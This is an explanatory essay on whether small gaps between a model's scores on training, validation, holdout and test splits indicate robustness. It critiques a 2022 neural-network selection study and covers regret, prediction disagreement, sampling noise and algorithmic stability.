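# Does low disagreement across data splits show that a model is robust?

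## The hypothesis and the two meanings of disagreement

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a model that recognises boats, a developer collects photographs, labels each one "boat" or "no boat", and runs a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The developer already has the labels for these photographs and wants the model to do well on photographs outside the collection. The standard way to estimate this is to keep some photographs out of training and score the model on them.

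Many practitioners think these scores carry a further piece of information. If a model scores about the same on its training examples as on the examples the developer kept back, the belief goes, it will also hold up on new data, and a developer with several candidates should choose partly on that basis. Farias, Ludermir and Bastos-Filho (2022), in *Have we been Naive to Select Machine Learning Models?*, put this forward as a hypothesis about neural networks, and people still build it into their methods. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, proposed choosing among saved versions of a text classifier by the formula

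$$\text{score} = F_{\text{val}} - |F_{\text{val}} - F_{\text{train}}|$$

where $F$ is the F1 score, a relative of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. A version with 0.98 on training data and 0.92 on validation data gets 0.86. A version with 0.90 and 0.89 gets 0.88 and wins, although its validation result is lower. The reason Valdes Gonzalez gave is that a classifier in production has to behave consistently under noise and moderate changes in the data. The selection score in *Validation-Frontier Representation Selection under Constrained Observation* (2026) likewise subtracts a weighted gap between training and validation accuracy. *A hierarchy of physics-embedded neural operators for structural dynamic surrogate modeling* (2026) includes a similar score, but only as a diagnostic, with a warning that it gives no independent estimate of performance on new data.

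### The four splits and overfitting

A developer divides a dataset into parts called splits. Out of 10,000 photographs, 7,000 might go into the training set, to which the developer fits the model. Another 1,000 form the validation set, which the developer uses for tuning, stopping training when the score on it no longer improves. The developer uses a holdout set of 1,000 to choose among the finished candidates. The last 1,000 are the test set, and ideally the developer scores the model on them once, after making every other choice. Many projects have only three splits and use one set for both tuning and choosing. Many writers also use "holdout" for any data outside the training set.

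The extra sets exist because tuning also fits a model to data. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* explains that each time a developer changes a setting in response to the validation score, a little information about the validation data leaks into the model. After enough rounds, the model does well on the validation set partly because the developer has tuned it to that set.

A model overfits when it fits peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur in other data. *Deep Learning with Python* demonstrates an extreme case with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. When the labels are shuffled so that they bear no relation to the images, even a fairly small neural network still reduces its training error. Its validation error does not improve, because the shuffled labels contain no pattern to learn. A boat detector with 99% accuracy on training photographs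 and 80% on test photographs overfits less severely.

A large drop in accuracy from training to test is therefore the usual sign of overfitting, and the hypothesis infers that a small drop is a sign of robustness. The hypothesis is also attractive because the obvious alternative, choosing the model with the highest validation score, can reward luck. Suppose a hundred candidates all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the developer scores each on 1,000 validation photographs. If their mistakes are independent, the luckiest will typically score above 92%, but it can be expected to score only about 90% on new photographs. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) uses this kind of drop to argue for adding a second selection criterion, though it proposes a different measure of stability. A model with similar scores across splits at least shows no obvious sign of having been chosen by luck.

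Still, the reverse reading does not follow from the original one. An underfit model, one too simple for its task, makes many mistakes on both training and validation data, so its gap is small. A very good model can also have a wide gap. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that the best predictive models in deep learning often do far better on training data than on holdout data. The chapter treats the gap as a concern only to the extent that it prevents a lower error on new data.

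### New data from the same source, and from another

All four splits in the boat example come from one pile of photographs. Data from the same source as the training data, gathered in the same way, is in-distribution. Data from a different source or different conditions is out-of-distribution. Let $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y)$ be the probability of input $X$ with label $Y$ in the training data, and $P_{\text{new}}(X,Y)$ the same probability in the data the model is later used on. A distribution shift occurs when the two differ. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a recommender system trained on users in the United States and then used in other countries, and an image model trained on photographs and then used to recognise paintings. From here on, robustness means keeping high accuracy under distribution shift.

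This makes the phrase "new data" ambiguous. The test set is new because it was not used in training, but randomly dividing one pile gives every split the same kind of content. The difference matters most when the pile contains a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of a blue background that tends to accompany boats. Suppose 95% of the boat photographs in the pile show blue water and only 5% of the other photographs do. A model that answers "boat" only when a photograph shows blue water will score about 95% on all four splits. It will miss every boat in photographs from a boatyard where the boats all stand on dry concrete. Real systems make this type of mistake. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) includes a case in which a model mistakes a person walking with ski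 poles for a person skiing.

Some misleading features do produce a gap between training and validation scores. *Deep Learning with Python* gives the example of a set of reviews in which the word "cherimoya", an Andean fruit, occurs only once, in a negative review. A model may learn to associate the word with negative reviews. Other reviews from the same source need not repeat this accident of the training sample, so the model's validation score can suffer. The blue water, by contrast, is a property of the whole source, so it appears in the validation photographs too.

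Wrong labels in the data, called label noise, also complicate the scores. MNIST contains some mislabeled digits. If 5% of the boat labels are wrong in every split, a model that gets every photograph right will score about 95% on each one, because the scoring marks its correct answer wrong wherever the label is wrong. A model that scores 100% on the training set has reproduced about 350 wrong labels. Noise in the validation or holdout set also affects the choice among candidates, because a model can gain a point or two by happening to match the wrong labels.

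### Score gap and prediction disagreement

Writers use "disagreement" for two different quantities, and much of the confusion about the hypothesis comes from moving between them.

The score gap concerns one model and two sets of data. If $s_A(f)$ is the score of model $f$ on split $A$, and $s_B(f)$ its score on split $B$, then

$$\text{gap}_{A,B}(f) = |s_A(f) - s_B(f)|$$

The hypothesis concerns the average gap between a model's scores on each pair of splits. Four splits make six pairs. A model that scores 96% on training, 91% on validation, 90% on holdout and 89% on test has gaps of 5, 6, 7, 1, 2 and 1 points, which average about 3.7 points. Computing this average requires labels for every split.

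Prediction disagreement concerns two models and one set of data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, define it for models $f$ and $g$ as the probability that their answers differ on an input $X$:

$$\text{Dis}(f,g) = \Pr[f(X) \neq g(X)]$$

To estimate disagreement, a developer runs both models on the same inputs and counts the mismatches. This requires no labels, which is a large part of why the measure is useful in practice. The two models usually come from the same training method but differ in their data splits or in the random numbers that training started from. Disagreement can also be defined for the method itself. If a developer trains many copies and a share $q_k$ of them give answer $k$ on a particular input, two copies picked at random disagree on that input with probability $1 - \sum_k q_k^2$. *What Interpolators Store and What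 They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) uses this formula for independently trained copies. If 80% of the copies answer "boat" and 20% answer "no boat", the probability is $1 - 0.64 - 0.04 = 0.32$.

Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many predictions. Suppose two boat detectors each have 90% accuracy on the same 1,000 test photographs. The difference between their scores is zero, and each is wrong on 100 photographs. If they are wrong on the same 100, they give identical answers everywhere and their prediction disagreement is 0%. If they are wrong on entirely different photographs, they differ on 200 of them, or 20%. This is the maximum, because at least one detector is wrong wherever they differ, and they make only 200 errors in total. In general, two models with error $\varepsilon$ can disagree on anything from 0 to $2\varepsilon$ of inputs, as Jiang and colleagues note.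 If the errors were independent, the formula for chance overlap in *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives an expected agreement of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$, so the detectors would differ on the other 18% of photographs. Two models with equal accuracy may therefore reach their answers in quite different ways.

One quantity also doesn't determine the other when each model has a score gap of its own. Two detectors might both score 100% on training photographs and 90% on test photographs, with the same test mistakes. Each has a score gap of 10 points, but their prediction disagreement is zero. Both quantities can also be zero when the model is useless. If half the photographs in every split show boats, a model that always answers "no boat" scores 50% on each split, and two copies of it never disagree.

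### Three questions and a measure of regret

"Does low disagreement show that a model is robust?" bundles together questions that can have different answers, and one can put each of them to either kind of disagreement:

1. Does low disagreement predict low error on more data of the same kind?
2. Does it predict high accuracy under distribution shift?
3. Does choosing a model by it work better than choosing the model with the highest validation score?

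Even if low disagreement across splits shows that a model is robust on data of the same kind, it doesn't settle whether the model is robust to shift. The blue-water detector's similar scores across splits accurately predict how it will do on more photographs from the same collection, but they are a terrible guide to how it will do in the boatyard.

Choosing between models is a separate question, and people overlook it more easily. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a measure that correlates with performance on new data from one that can pick the best model. A crude measure may track accuracy well across hundreds of models with accuracies between 40% and 95%, but a developer rarely chooses from such a range. The serious candidates may all lie within two points of each other, and the same measure may be no better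 than chance at choosing between them. Under shift, a measure can also predict accuracy poorly but still be a sound way to choose. For example, every candidate may lose twenty points on data from a new source while their order stays the same, so the model with the highest validation score is still the best choice even though its score overestimates its accuracy on the new data.

The question about choosing needs a measure of its own, and the usual one is regret, the error of the model that a selection rule picks minus the error of the best candidate available:

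$$\text{regret} = \text{err}(f_{\text{chosen}}) - \min_j \text{err}(f_j)$$

Nikolaou uses this definition to compare selection rules. The following invented figures show how it works for three boat detectors.

| Detector | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Score gap (points) | Error, same source | Error, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 92% | 7 | 8% | 30% |
| B | 95% | 92.5% | 2.5 | 9% | 22% |
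| C | 89% | 88% | 1 | 12% | 18% |

A developer who chooses the model with the highest validation score picks B, and one who chooses the model with the smallest gap picks C. On data from the same source, A is the best candidate, so B has a regret of one point and C has a regret of four. On data from the new source, the order reverses, so C is the best candidate and has no regret, while B has a regret of four points. If real models behaved like these three, the hypothesis would be bad advice for a developer whose data stays the same and good advice for one who expects a shift.

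Regret depends on the pool of candidates. A rule has zero regret if it picks the best of ten poor models, and any rule has low regret when the candidates perform similarly, so a useful comparison also gives the regret of a random choice. In the table, picking a detector at random would give an average regret of 1.7 points on data from the same source and 5.3 points on data from the new one.

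## The neural-network selection study that set out the hypothesis

Farias and colleagues arrived at the hypothesis while working out how to choose one network from the thousands of small neural networks they could train at once. With so many candidates, the network with the highest holdout score probably owes part of its lead to luck. They therefore also considered the training and validation scores, and favoured networks whose scores on all the splits are high and close together. They call this closeness "High Robustness" and list it as one of four properties of an ideal model, along with high accuracy on unseen data, few neurons, and a training run that does not stop too early. They use "robustness" loosely, to mean similar scores on parts of one dataset, with no distribution shift involved.

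### The argument from noise

The argument treats labels as part pattern and part noise. Let $M$ be the best possible model of the task and $\epsilon$ the noise, which no model should learn. Then for the four splits

$$
\begin{aligned}
Y_{\text{train}} &= M(X_{\text{train}}) + \epsilon_{\text{train}} \\
Y_{\text{val}} &= M(X_{\text{val}}) + \epsilon_{\text{val}} \\
Y_{\text{holdout}} &= M(X_{\text{holdout}}) + \epsilon_{\text{holdout}} \\
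Y_{\text{test}} &= M(X_{\text{test}}) + \epsilon_{\text{test}}
\end{aligned}
$$

$M$ is the same in every line, but the noise differs. As with the wrong boat labels, a network can gain by matching noise, either $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ when it memorises its training labels or $\epsilon_{\text{holdout}}$ when it wins on the holdout set by luck. Farias and colleagues therefore want high scores on training, validation and holdout data at the same time. Adding the three together gives

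$$3M + \epsilon_{\text{train}} + \epsilon_{\text{val}} + \epsilon_{\text{holdout}}$$

so the pattern counts three times and each noise term only once.

In the study's illustration, a holdout set has 100 examples, 20 of which have the wrong label. One network agrees with all 100 labels and scores 100%. Another agrees with the 80 correct labels and none of the wrong ones, and scores 80%. A developer who looks only at the holdout score picks the first network, although the second is better.

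The example is sound but extreme. Neither network trained on the holdout labels, so the first could get its score by luck only if its 20 real mistakes fell on exactly the 20 mislabelled examples. In practice, this kind of luck raises a score by much less. A network could also match the wrong labels because it learned a pattern in the labelling errors from the training data. But that pattern would probably be in all four splits, so comparing scores across them wouldn't reveal it.

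Adding the validation and holdout scores reduces the role of luck, since two sets make a larger sample than one. But the training procedure has adjusted the network to fit $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$, so adding the training score gives the network credit for noise it has memorised. The sum also depends only on how high the scores are, not on how close together they are, so it gives no reason to prefer a small gap.

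Farias and colleagues rely on a thought experiment. Suppose a dataset contains every possible move in a game, and a network learns all of them perfectly. It will score 100% on any split. If the network instead learns from a random 80% of the moves and gets 90% of cases right, they expect it to score about 90% on each split. This would show at most that an ideal network scores the same on every split, which is also true of the detector that always answers "no boat".

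### Models A and B

Farias and colleagues then ask which of two models a developer should choose.

| Model | Training | Validation | Holdout | Test | Mean gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 7.3 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.5 |

The last column is calculated from the other four. A's six pairwise gaps are 5, 7, 14, 2, 9 and 7 points, and B's are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Farias and colleagues say B is "probably more robust", because A's very high training and validation scores are typical of an overfitted model.

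Yet both models score 0.85 on the test set, the one split that is supposed to play no part in training or choosing a model. B's advantage is that its holdout score, also 0.85, was accurate, while A's holdout score of 0.92 was 7 points too high. An accurate holdout score is useful when deciding whether a model is good enough to use, but it is no reason to expect B to make fewer mistakes than A on new data, from the same source or from another.

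Another problem with the example is that the selection rules meant to put the idea into practice pick A. A developer who doesn't use the test set to choose a model sees three scores for each, and A's are all higher. Farias and colleagues recommend selecting for high scores on those three splits, so their rule picks A. Valdes Gonzalez's gap-penalised formula also picks A, with 0.89 against 0.84. A rule of that form would pick B only if it multiplied the gap by more than 2.25.

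### 5,600 networks and ten matched folds

The experiment used multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Each had a single hidden layer of 1 to 100 neurons and one of seven activation functions (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output), which gave 700 architectures. The researchers trained eight copies of each, or 5,600 networks per run. This was feasible because they had developed a method for training many networks at the same time. In *Embarrassingly Parallel Independent Training of Multi-Layer Perceptrons with Heterogeneous Architectures*, Farias, Ludermir and Bastos-Filho (2022) tested the method with 10,000 networks and found it 10 to 10,000 times faster than training them one after another.

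The researchers cut each dataset into ten equal parts, called folds. One fold was the test set in every run, and another was the holdout set. Each of an architecture's eight copies used a different one of the remaining eight folds for validation and the other seven for training. Training ended when the validation result had not improved for ten passes through the data. Nine folds took turns as the holdout set, and the researchers repeated the procedure once, for a total of 18 runs per dataset.

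They also built the folds to resemble each other, using a method from *Similarity Based Stratified Splitting* (Farias, Ludermir and Bastos-Filho, 2020). The method finds the example most similar to all the others with the same label, adds its nine nearest neighbours, and randomly assigns one of the ten to each fold. It then repeats this with the remaining examples. Every test example therefore tends to have very similar examples in the training set.

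In the 2020 experiments, on 22 datasets and four types of classifier, the average gap between training and test accuracy was 8.1 points with ordinary folds and between 7.2 and 7.4 points with matched ones, using the same classifiers and settings. A developer can therefore narrow the gap by changing how the data is divided, which is a reason not to treat it purely as a property of the model.

All the data came from small public tables, with between 126 and 6,430 rows, on subjects such as diabetes, credit and blood transfusion. The text of the 2022 study gives the number of datasets as 14, but its table lists 16. Fourteen is probably right, because the reported total of 1,411,200 networks equals 5,600 × 18 × 14 and the charts leave out two of the listed datasets, "tic-tac-toe" and "vehicle". The smallest table has test folds of about 13 rows, so a single mistake lowers accuracy on a fold by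 about 8 points, and chance alone can produce gaps as large as any in the study.

### Ranking networks with TOPSIS

To combine several scores into one ranking, Farias and colleagues used TOPSIS, the Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution. It is a general method for decisions with several criteria, and it works as follows:

1. Make a table with one row for each network and one column for each criterion, such as training, validation and holdout accuracy.
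2. Rescale the columns so that their values are comparable, and multiply each column by a weight. Farias and colleagues gave every criterion the same weight.
3. Put together an imaginary ideal network from the best value in each column, and an imaginary worst network from the worst value in each column.
4. For each real network, calculate the distance $d^+$ to the ideal and the distance $d^-$ to the worst. These are ordinary straight-line distances, with each criterion as one dimension.
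5. Rank the networks by their closeness to the ideal,

$$C = \frac{d^-}{d^+ + d^-}$$

which is 1 for a network that equals the ideal and 0 for one that equals the worst.

Farias and colleagues then removed every network for which another was at least as good on all criteria and better on at least one. They chose the highest-ranked network that remained.

If models A and B are the only candidates and the criteria are training, validation and holdout accuracy, A is best on all three. A therefore matches the ideal, with $C = 1$, and B matches the worst, with $C = 0$. TOPSIS does tend to avoid candidates with uneven scores, such as a network with very high holdout accuracy and poor validation accuracy. But the score gap is not one of its criteria, and none of the study's selection policies minimises it. The researchers measured the gap afterwards, on the selected networks.

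### Adding training and validation scores to the holdout score

The comparison that bears most directly on the hypothesis is between two policies. "Holdout" picks the network with the highest holdout accuracy. "TTVH" uses TOPSIS to look for high training, validation and holdout accuracy together. (The first T is for TOPSIS, and the other letters are for the criteria.)

Networks selected with Holdout averaged 85.54% test accuracy, against 85.42% for those selected with TTVH. Farias and colleagues found no significant difference between the two using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences lean consistently in one direction. The mean gap over the six pairs of splits was 3.94 points with Holdout and 3.84 with TTVH, a significant difference. The researchers conclude that developers should use TTVH because it does not significantly reduce accuracy and "probably indicates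 a more robust selection".

A tenth of a point is a very small effect, and most of it came from the gap between training and validation accuracy, which fell from 2.77 points to 2.26 in the published averages. This gap is one of the six pairs averaged, so its fall lowers the mean by about 0.085 points. The gap between holdout and test accuracy, which is more informative about unseen data, fell only from 6.37 points to 6.26. So TTVH mainly narrowed the gap between two splits whose scores it was using as criteria. The significance test also calls for some caution, because the 18 runs on a dataset share a test fold and most of their training data, so they are far from independent.

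Much of the gap between holdout and test accuracy may be unrelated to selection. Across all the networks in the study, accuracy averaged 84.28% on the holdout folds and 80.97% on the test folds. This comparison involves no selection, so the 3.3-point difference suggests that the test folds were harder. For the networks that Holdout picked, the average gap was 6.2 points, so roughly half of the apparent penalty for over-searching was present before any selection.

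Farias and colleagues also point out that the network with the best holdout score was often not the best on the test set, and take this as evidence against choosing by holdout score alone. But any policy that doesn't use the test set, including TTVH, will often miss the network that does best on it. To argue against choosing by holdout score, they would need to show that another policy does better, and TTVH did not do better on test accuracy.

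### The policies that ignore the test set

The study includes seven policies that choose among individual networks without using the test score. Three of them add a preference for few neurons (N). Of those three, one also favours networks that stopped training late (E, for end) and another favours those that stopped early (B, for beginning). The results are averages over all datasets and runs.

| Policy | What it favours | Neurons | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Mean gap (points) |
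|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Training score | 73.5 | 92.45% | 85.06% | 4.66 |
| Validation | Validation score | 47.0 | 87.85% | 84.25% | 4.38 |
| Holdout | Holdout score | 76.4 | 92.08% | 85.54% | 3.94 |
| TTVH | All three scores | 76.0 | 91.49% | 85.42% | 3.84 |
| TTVHN | All three scores, few neurons | 10.3 | 87.59% | 82.90% | 3.54 |
| TTVHNE | All three scores, few neurons, late stop | 10.8 | 87.53% | 82.96% | 3.41 |
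| TTVHNB | All three scores, few neurons, early stop | 13.8 | 83.41% | 80.48% | 3.34 |

The three policies with the smallest gaps have the three lowest test accuracies. Farias and colleagues do not make this comparison, which combines results from separate places in their published tables.

Accuracy is lower on every split with TTVHNB than with TTVH. Training accuracy falls by 8 points and test accuracy by 5, so the gap narrows because the highest score drops the most. The networks TTVHNB picks stopped training after 18 passes through the data on average, compared with 83 for TTVH. These small networks had barely begun to learn, so they were probably underfit.

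Averaged across the pools, the best network had a test accuracy of 90.61%. Relative to that, the regret is 5.1 points for holdout, 5.2 for TTVH and 10.1 for TTVHNB. Choosing a network at random would give a regret of 9.6 points, so TTVHNB, the policy with the smallest gap, did slightly worse than chance. All four regrets are too high by the same amount, because the best of 5,600 networks on a small test fold owes some of its accuracy to luck, but this doesn't affect the differences between them.

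The table does not show that a small gap causes low accuracy. The three policies at the bottom all penalise neurons, and a policy that directly penalised the gap might pick quite different networks. A smaller gap can also come with a smaller loss of accuracy. Farias and colleagues tried what they describe as the most common approach, which is to average the validation scores of the eight copies of each architecture, take the best architecture, and then take its best copy. The resulting networks had a test accuracy of 85.14% and a mean gap of 3.52 points. Compared with Holdout, this narrowed the gap by 0.42 points, about four times as much as TTVH did, and lowered test accuracy by 0.4 points. For a developer who wanted a smaller gap for its own sake, averaging would be a more obvious starting point than TOPSIS.

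### Why the policies that use the test score are no evidence

Some of the study's results seem to support the hypothesis much better. A policy called THT, which uses TOPSIS to select for high holdout and test accuracy, picked networks with 89.65% test accuracy and a mean gap of only 2.67 points. TTVHT, which selects for high accuracy on all four splits, picked networks with 88.88% test accuracy and a mean gap of 2.48 points. Both policies found networks with small gaps and high test accuracy, and Farias and colleagues suggest that TTVHT comes closest to picking the model a developer should want.

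But these policies selected networks partly by their test scores, so those scores no longer estimate accuracy on unseen data. Selecting them this way also narrows the gap automatically, because test accuracy was usually the lowest of the four scores, and favouring networks with unusually high test accuracy raises it towards the others. This would happen even if all the networks were equally good and differed only in luck. The researchers would have needed a fifth split, not used by any policy, to find out whether the chosen networks were really better, but they had none.

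The policy that picks the highest test score shows how large the effect can be. Its networks scored 90.61% on the test folds but only 87.68% on the holdout folds, even though the holdout folds were easier for the average network. Farias and colleagues accept that nobody should select models this way in practice, and include these policies as an upper bound. The policies are reasonable for that purpose, but they can't also count as evidence that balanced scores identify better models.

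### Robustness was inferred

The larger problem is that the study has no out-of-distribution data, and so no measurement of how the networks perform under changed conditions. All the folds came from the same table, and the matching procedure made them more alike than random division would have. Farias and colleagues state that a model's robustness is inversely related to the differences between its scores, show that TTVH makes those differences slightly smaller, and infer that its networks are more robust.

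They knew that more evidence was needed and proposed comparing selection policies under adversarial attack, where someone deliberately alters the inputs to cause mistakes. In *Embarrassingly Parallel Autoconstructive Multilayer Perceptron Neural Networks*, the doctoral thesis that reprints the study, Farias (2022) also proposes dividing a large dataset into the usual splits plus several separate test subsets, to see whether networks chosen by several criteria have steadier scores across the subsets. Farias expects that they will. This experiment would test the hypothesis if the subsets came from different places or periods, but with random subsets of one dataset it would again measure steadiness within a single source.

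Later researchers have tried related ideas and found little support for the hypothesis. In *A hierarchy of physics-embedded neural operators for structural dynamic surrogate modeling*, a study of networks that predict how structures vibrate, a gap-penalised score changed the choice of saved version for only one model. The two versions had errors of 4.53% and 4.54%, so the choice of rule hardly mattered.

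Bhattacharyya, Vaughan and Nair (2022), at the bank Wells Fargo, ran a more direct test in *Behavior of Hyper-Parameters for Selected Machine Learning Algorithms*. They trained thousands of versions of three types of model on data about loans and bicycle rentals, plus a simulated dataset. Where the version with the best validation result had a wide gap between training and validation error, they compared it with a strong alternative. They then made small random changes to the inputs and checked how well each version performed. These changes are a mild form of distribution shift, but the test does measure robustness, which Farias and colleagues only inferred.

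The results differed by model type. For random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees, the best version on the bicycle data had a validation error of 0.176 and a gap of 0.146, while the alternative had an error of 0.194 and a gap of 0.061. The two were about equally robust. For XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones, the wide-gap version was less robust, consistent with the hypothesis. For neural networks, which the hypothesis was originally about, the wide-gap version was more robust than its rival. These are too few pairs of models to establish a trend in either direction. Bhattacharyya and colleagues advise developers to test robustness separately before settling on a model, and treat a wide gap only as a sign of possible overfitting.

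## What mathematics says about small gaps between scores

A model's test error is its training error plus the difference between the two:

$$\text{err}_{\text{test}} = \text{err}_{\text{train}} + (\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \text{err}_{\text{train}})$$

Test error equals training error plus the gap between the two. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, uses this identity to explain the central trade-off in training. A developer wants the sum to be small, but the hypothesis concerns only the gap. A model with 2% training error and a 6-point gap has 8% test error, while a model with 15% training error and no gap has 15% test error.

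The extreme case is a constant predictor, such as the detector that always answers "no boat". Training has no effect on it, so its expected gap is zero. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of a method that always returns the same model and so cannot overfit, but is still no good.

A developer can narrow the gap between a model's scores by making some of its answers random. Suppose a boat detector has 99% accuracy on training photographs and 92% on validation photographs. If the developer replaces half of its answers, picked at random, with coin flips, its accuracy falls to 74.5% on the training photographs and 71% on the validation photographs. The gap halves, from 7 points to 3.5, even though the detector is much worse.

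At the other extreme are models that fit their training data almost perfectly, so the gap makes up nearly all of their test error. Nikolaou compares five learning methods on an artificial task whose labels are so noisy that no model can get below 15% error. All five have a training error of about 0.1%, but their excess risks run from 0.1 to 13.1 points, which puts their test errors between 15.1% and 28.1%. The best of the five has a gap of 15 points, while a constant predictor on the same task would have no gap and an error of 50%. Among the five, ranking by gap gives the same order as ranking by test error, but only because their training errors are nearly equal.

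For any model that scores higher in training than in validation, the gap-penalizing formula that Valdes Gonzalez proposed simplifies to $2F_{\text{val}} - F_{\text{train}}$. If two such models have the same validation score, the formula ranks the one with the lower training score higher. The identity doesn't justify this preference, because the two models' sums are equal. Justifying it would require some other reason, such as evidence that one of the validation scores owes more to luck.

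### How large a gap chance produces

Luck affects the gap too. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of $p$, and a developer scores it on two sets of $n$ examples from the same source, neither of which played any part in training. Each score varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. The average size of such a difference, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 of its standard deviation, so

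$$\mathbb{E}\,|\text{gap}| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model's true score is $p = 0.85$ on two splits of $n = 70$ examples each, each measured score has a standard deviation of 4.3 points and their difference has a standard deviation of 6.0 points. The two measured scores differ by 4.8 points on average, even though the true gap is zero.

In the selection study by Farias and colleagues, a typical fold had about 70 rows. The networks with the best holdout scores had about this accuracy, with an average gap of 6.4 points between holdout and test scores. Chance alone would produce a gap three-quarters as large.

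Chance can't be the whole explanation, because it would put the test score above the holdout score about half the time. The study's holdout scores were clearly higher on average, probably in part because the test folds were harder. But a developer has only one dataset and one pair of folds, and on folds of this size, chance alone produces a gap of more than 6.4 points over a quarter of the time. A gap of 5 or 6 points is therefore very weak evidence of overfitting, and a gap of zero is equally weak evidence against it.

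The average gap due to chance shrinks slowly as the splits get larger. It is 1.3 points with 1,000 examples in each set and 0.4 points with 10,000.

### The smallest gap among thousands of candidates

The problem gets worse when the developer uses the gap to choose a network. If 5,600 networks all have a true accuracy of 85% and are scored on two folds of 70 examples, each has about a 9% chance of getting the same number right on both, so about 530 of them would have a gap of zero. A rule that picks the smallest gap would be choosing arbitrarily among these 530.

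If the pool also contains bad networks, selecting for a zero gap does little to exclude them. A network with a true accuracy of 70% has a zero gap about 7% of the time, so a zero gap favours the 85% network over the 70% one by only about 1.3 to 1. A score of 60 out of 70 on the holdout examples favours the 85% network by more than 100 to 1. On small folds, nearly all the information about a network's accuracy comes from how high its scores are, rather than from the gap between them.

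Luck can also raise the highest score, sometimes by a lot. Rao, Fung and Rosales (2008), in *On the Dangers of Cross-Validation*, assigned labels to artificial data at random, so every method's true accuracy was 50%. They scored many methods by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on each example in turn after training on all the others. The best of 10 methods scored 61.9% on average, the best of 1,000 scored 74.8%, and the best of a million scored 85.6%.

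Ng (1997), in *Preventing "Overfitting" of Cross-Validation data*, concluded that when the validation data is noisy and the pool of candidates is large, a developer can do better by choosing a candidate whose validation error is not the lowest, because the lowest error may come partly from matching wrong labels by chance. Ng's method, LOOCVCV, estimates how many candidates a developer can compare before the winner starts to get worse, and uses that number to set how far below the top of the ranking to choose. It beat the usual rule of choosing the lowest validation error when tested on noisy artificial data, but could be too cautious when there was less noise, according to Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*.

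Farias and colleagues cite Ng in support of looking at more than one score. Ng's argument is a reason not to trust the single best validation score, but it doesn't support using the gap instead. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) points out that overfitting can affect any criterion that a developer optimises on a finite sample. A developer who picks the model with the smallest gap is optimising such a criterion.

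Schneider and colleagues examined how much damage selection luck does in practice by reanalysing seven large collections of tuning runs. In each run, a search tries many settings of a learning method and keeps the one with the best validation result. They left out runs where tuning hardly improved the test result at any point. In about 60% of the rest, the final choice was as good on the test data as any setting that had led earlier in the search. In about 10%, it was worse than the default or first setting tried. The harm varied a lot between collections, with almost none in one and severe harm in more than 15% of runs in others.

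They also distinguish this harm from the gap between validation and test error. A bad choice requires some gap, but a gap doesn't always lead to a bad choice, because developers use validation errors mainly to rank candidates. The model with the smaller gap can even be the wrong choice. For example, one candidate might have 10% error on both validation and test data, while another has 11% on validation data and 8% on test data. The first has the lower validation error and the smaller gap, but its test error is higher.

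### Algorithmic stability

In learning theory, a method is stable if removing or replacing one training example barely changes the model it produces. Stability guarantees a small gap between training error and error on new data from the same source. It is a property of the method and has to hold across possible training sets, so the scores of one trained model are not enough to establish it.

The connection to the gap is exact on average. Let $S$ be a training set, $z_i$ one of its examples, and $S^{(i)}$ the same set with $z_i$ replaced by a fresh example from the same source. Write $A_S$ for the model that method $A$ produces from $S$, and $\ell(f,z)$ for the loss of model $f$ on example $z$, a number that is larger the worse the answer. Let $R$ be the model's expected loss on new data from the same source and $R_{\text{emp}}$ its average loss on the training set. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David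 prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[R - R_{\text{emp}}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A_{S^{(i)}}, z_i) - \ell(A_S, z_i)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average extra loss on an example when the model has not trained on it. The first term averages to $R$ because $z_i$ is new data for a model trained without it, and the second averages to $R_{\text{emp}}$ because its model was trained on $z_i$. The expected gap therefore measures how much training on an example reduces a model's loss on it, on average.

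Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, turned a stricter version of stability into a guarantee that holds with high probability. A method has uniform stability $\beta$ if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any possible input by at most $\beta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set,

$$R \le R_{\text{emp}} + 2\beta + (4m\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

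Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $M$ is the largest possible loss, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The term $2\beta$ limits the average gap. The last term allows for an unlucky training set. Its $M$ part is ordinary sampling error, which would exist even for a constant predictor, and its $4m\beta$ part allows for the model changing with the training set.

With 10,000 training examples, a maximum loss of 1 and a 5% chance of failure, a $\beta$ of 0.0001 guarantees that $R$ is at most 0.061 above the training loss. If $\beta$ is 0.01, the bound is about 4.9 above the training loss, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1. The guarantee is informative only when $\beta$ shrinks about as fast as $1/m$.

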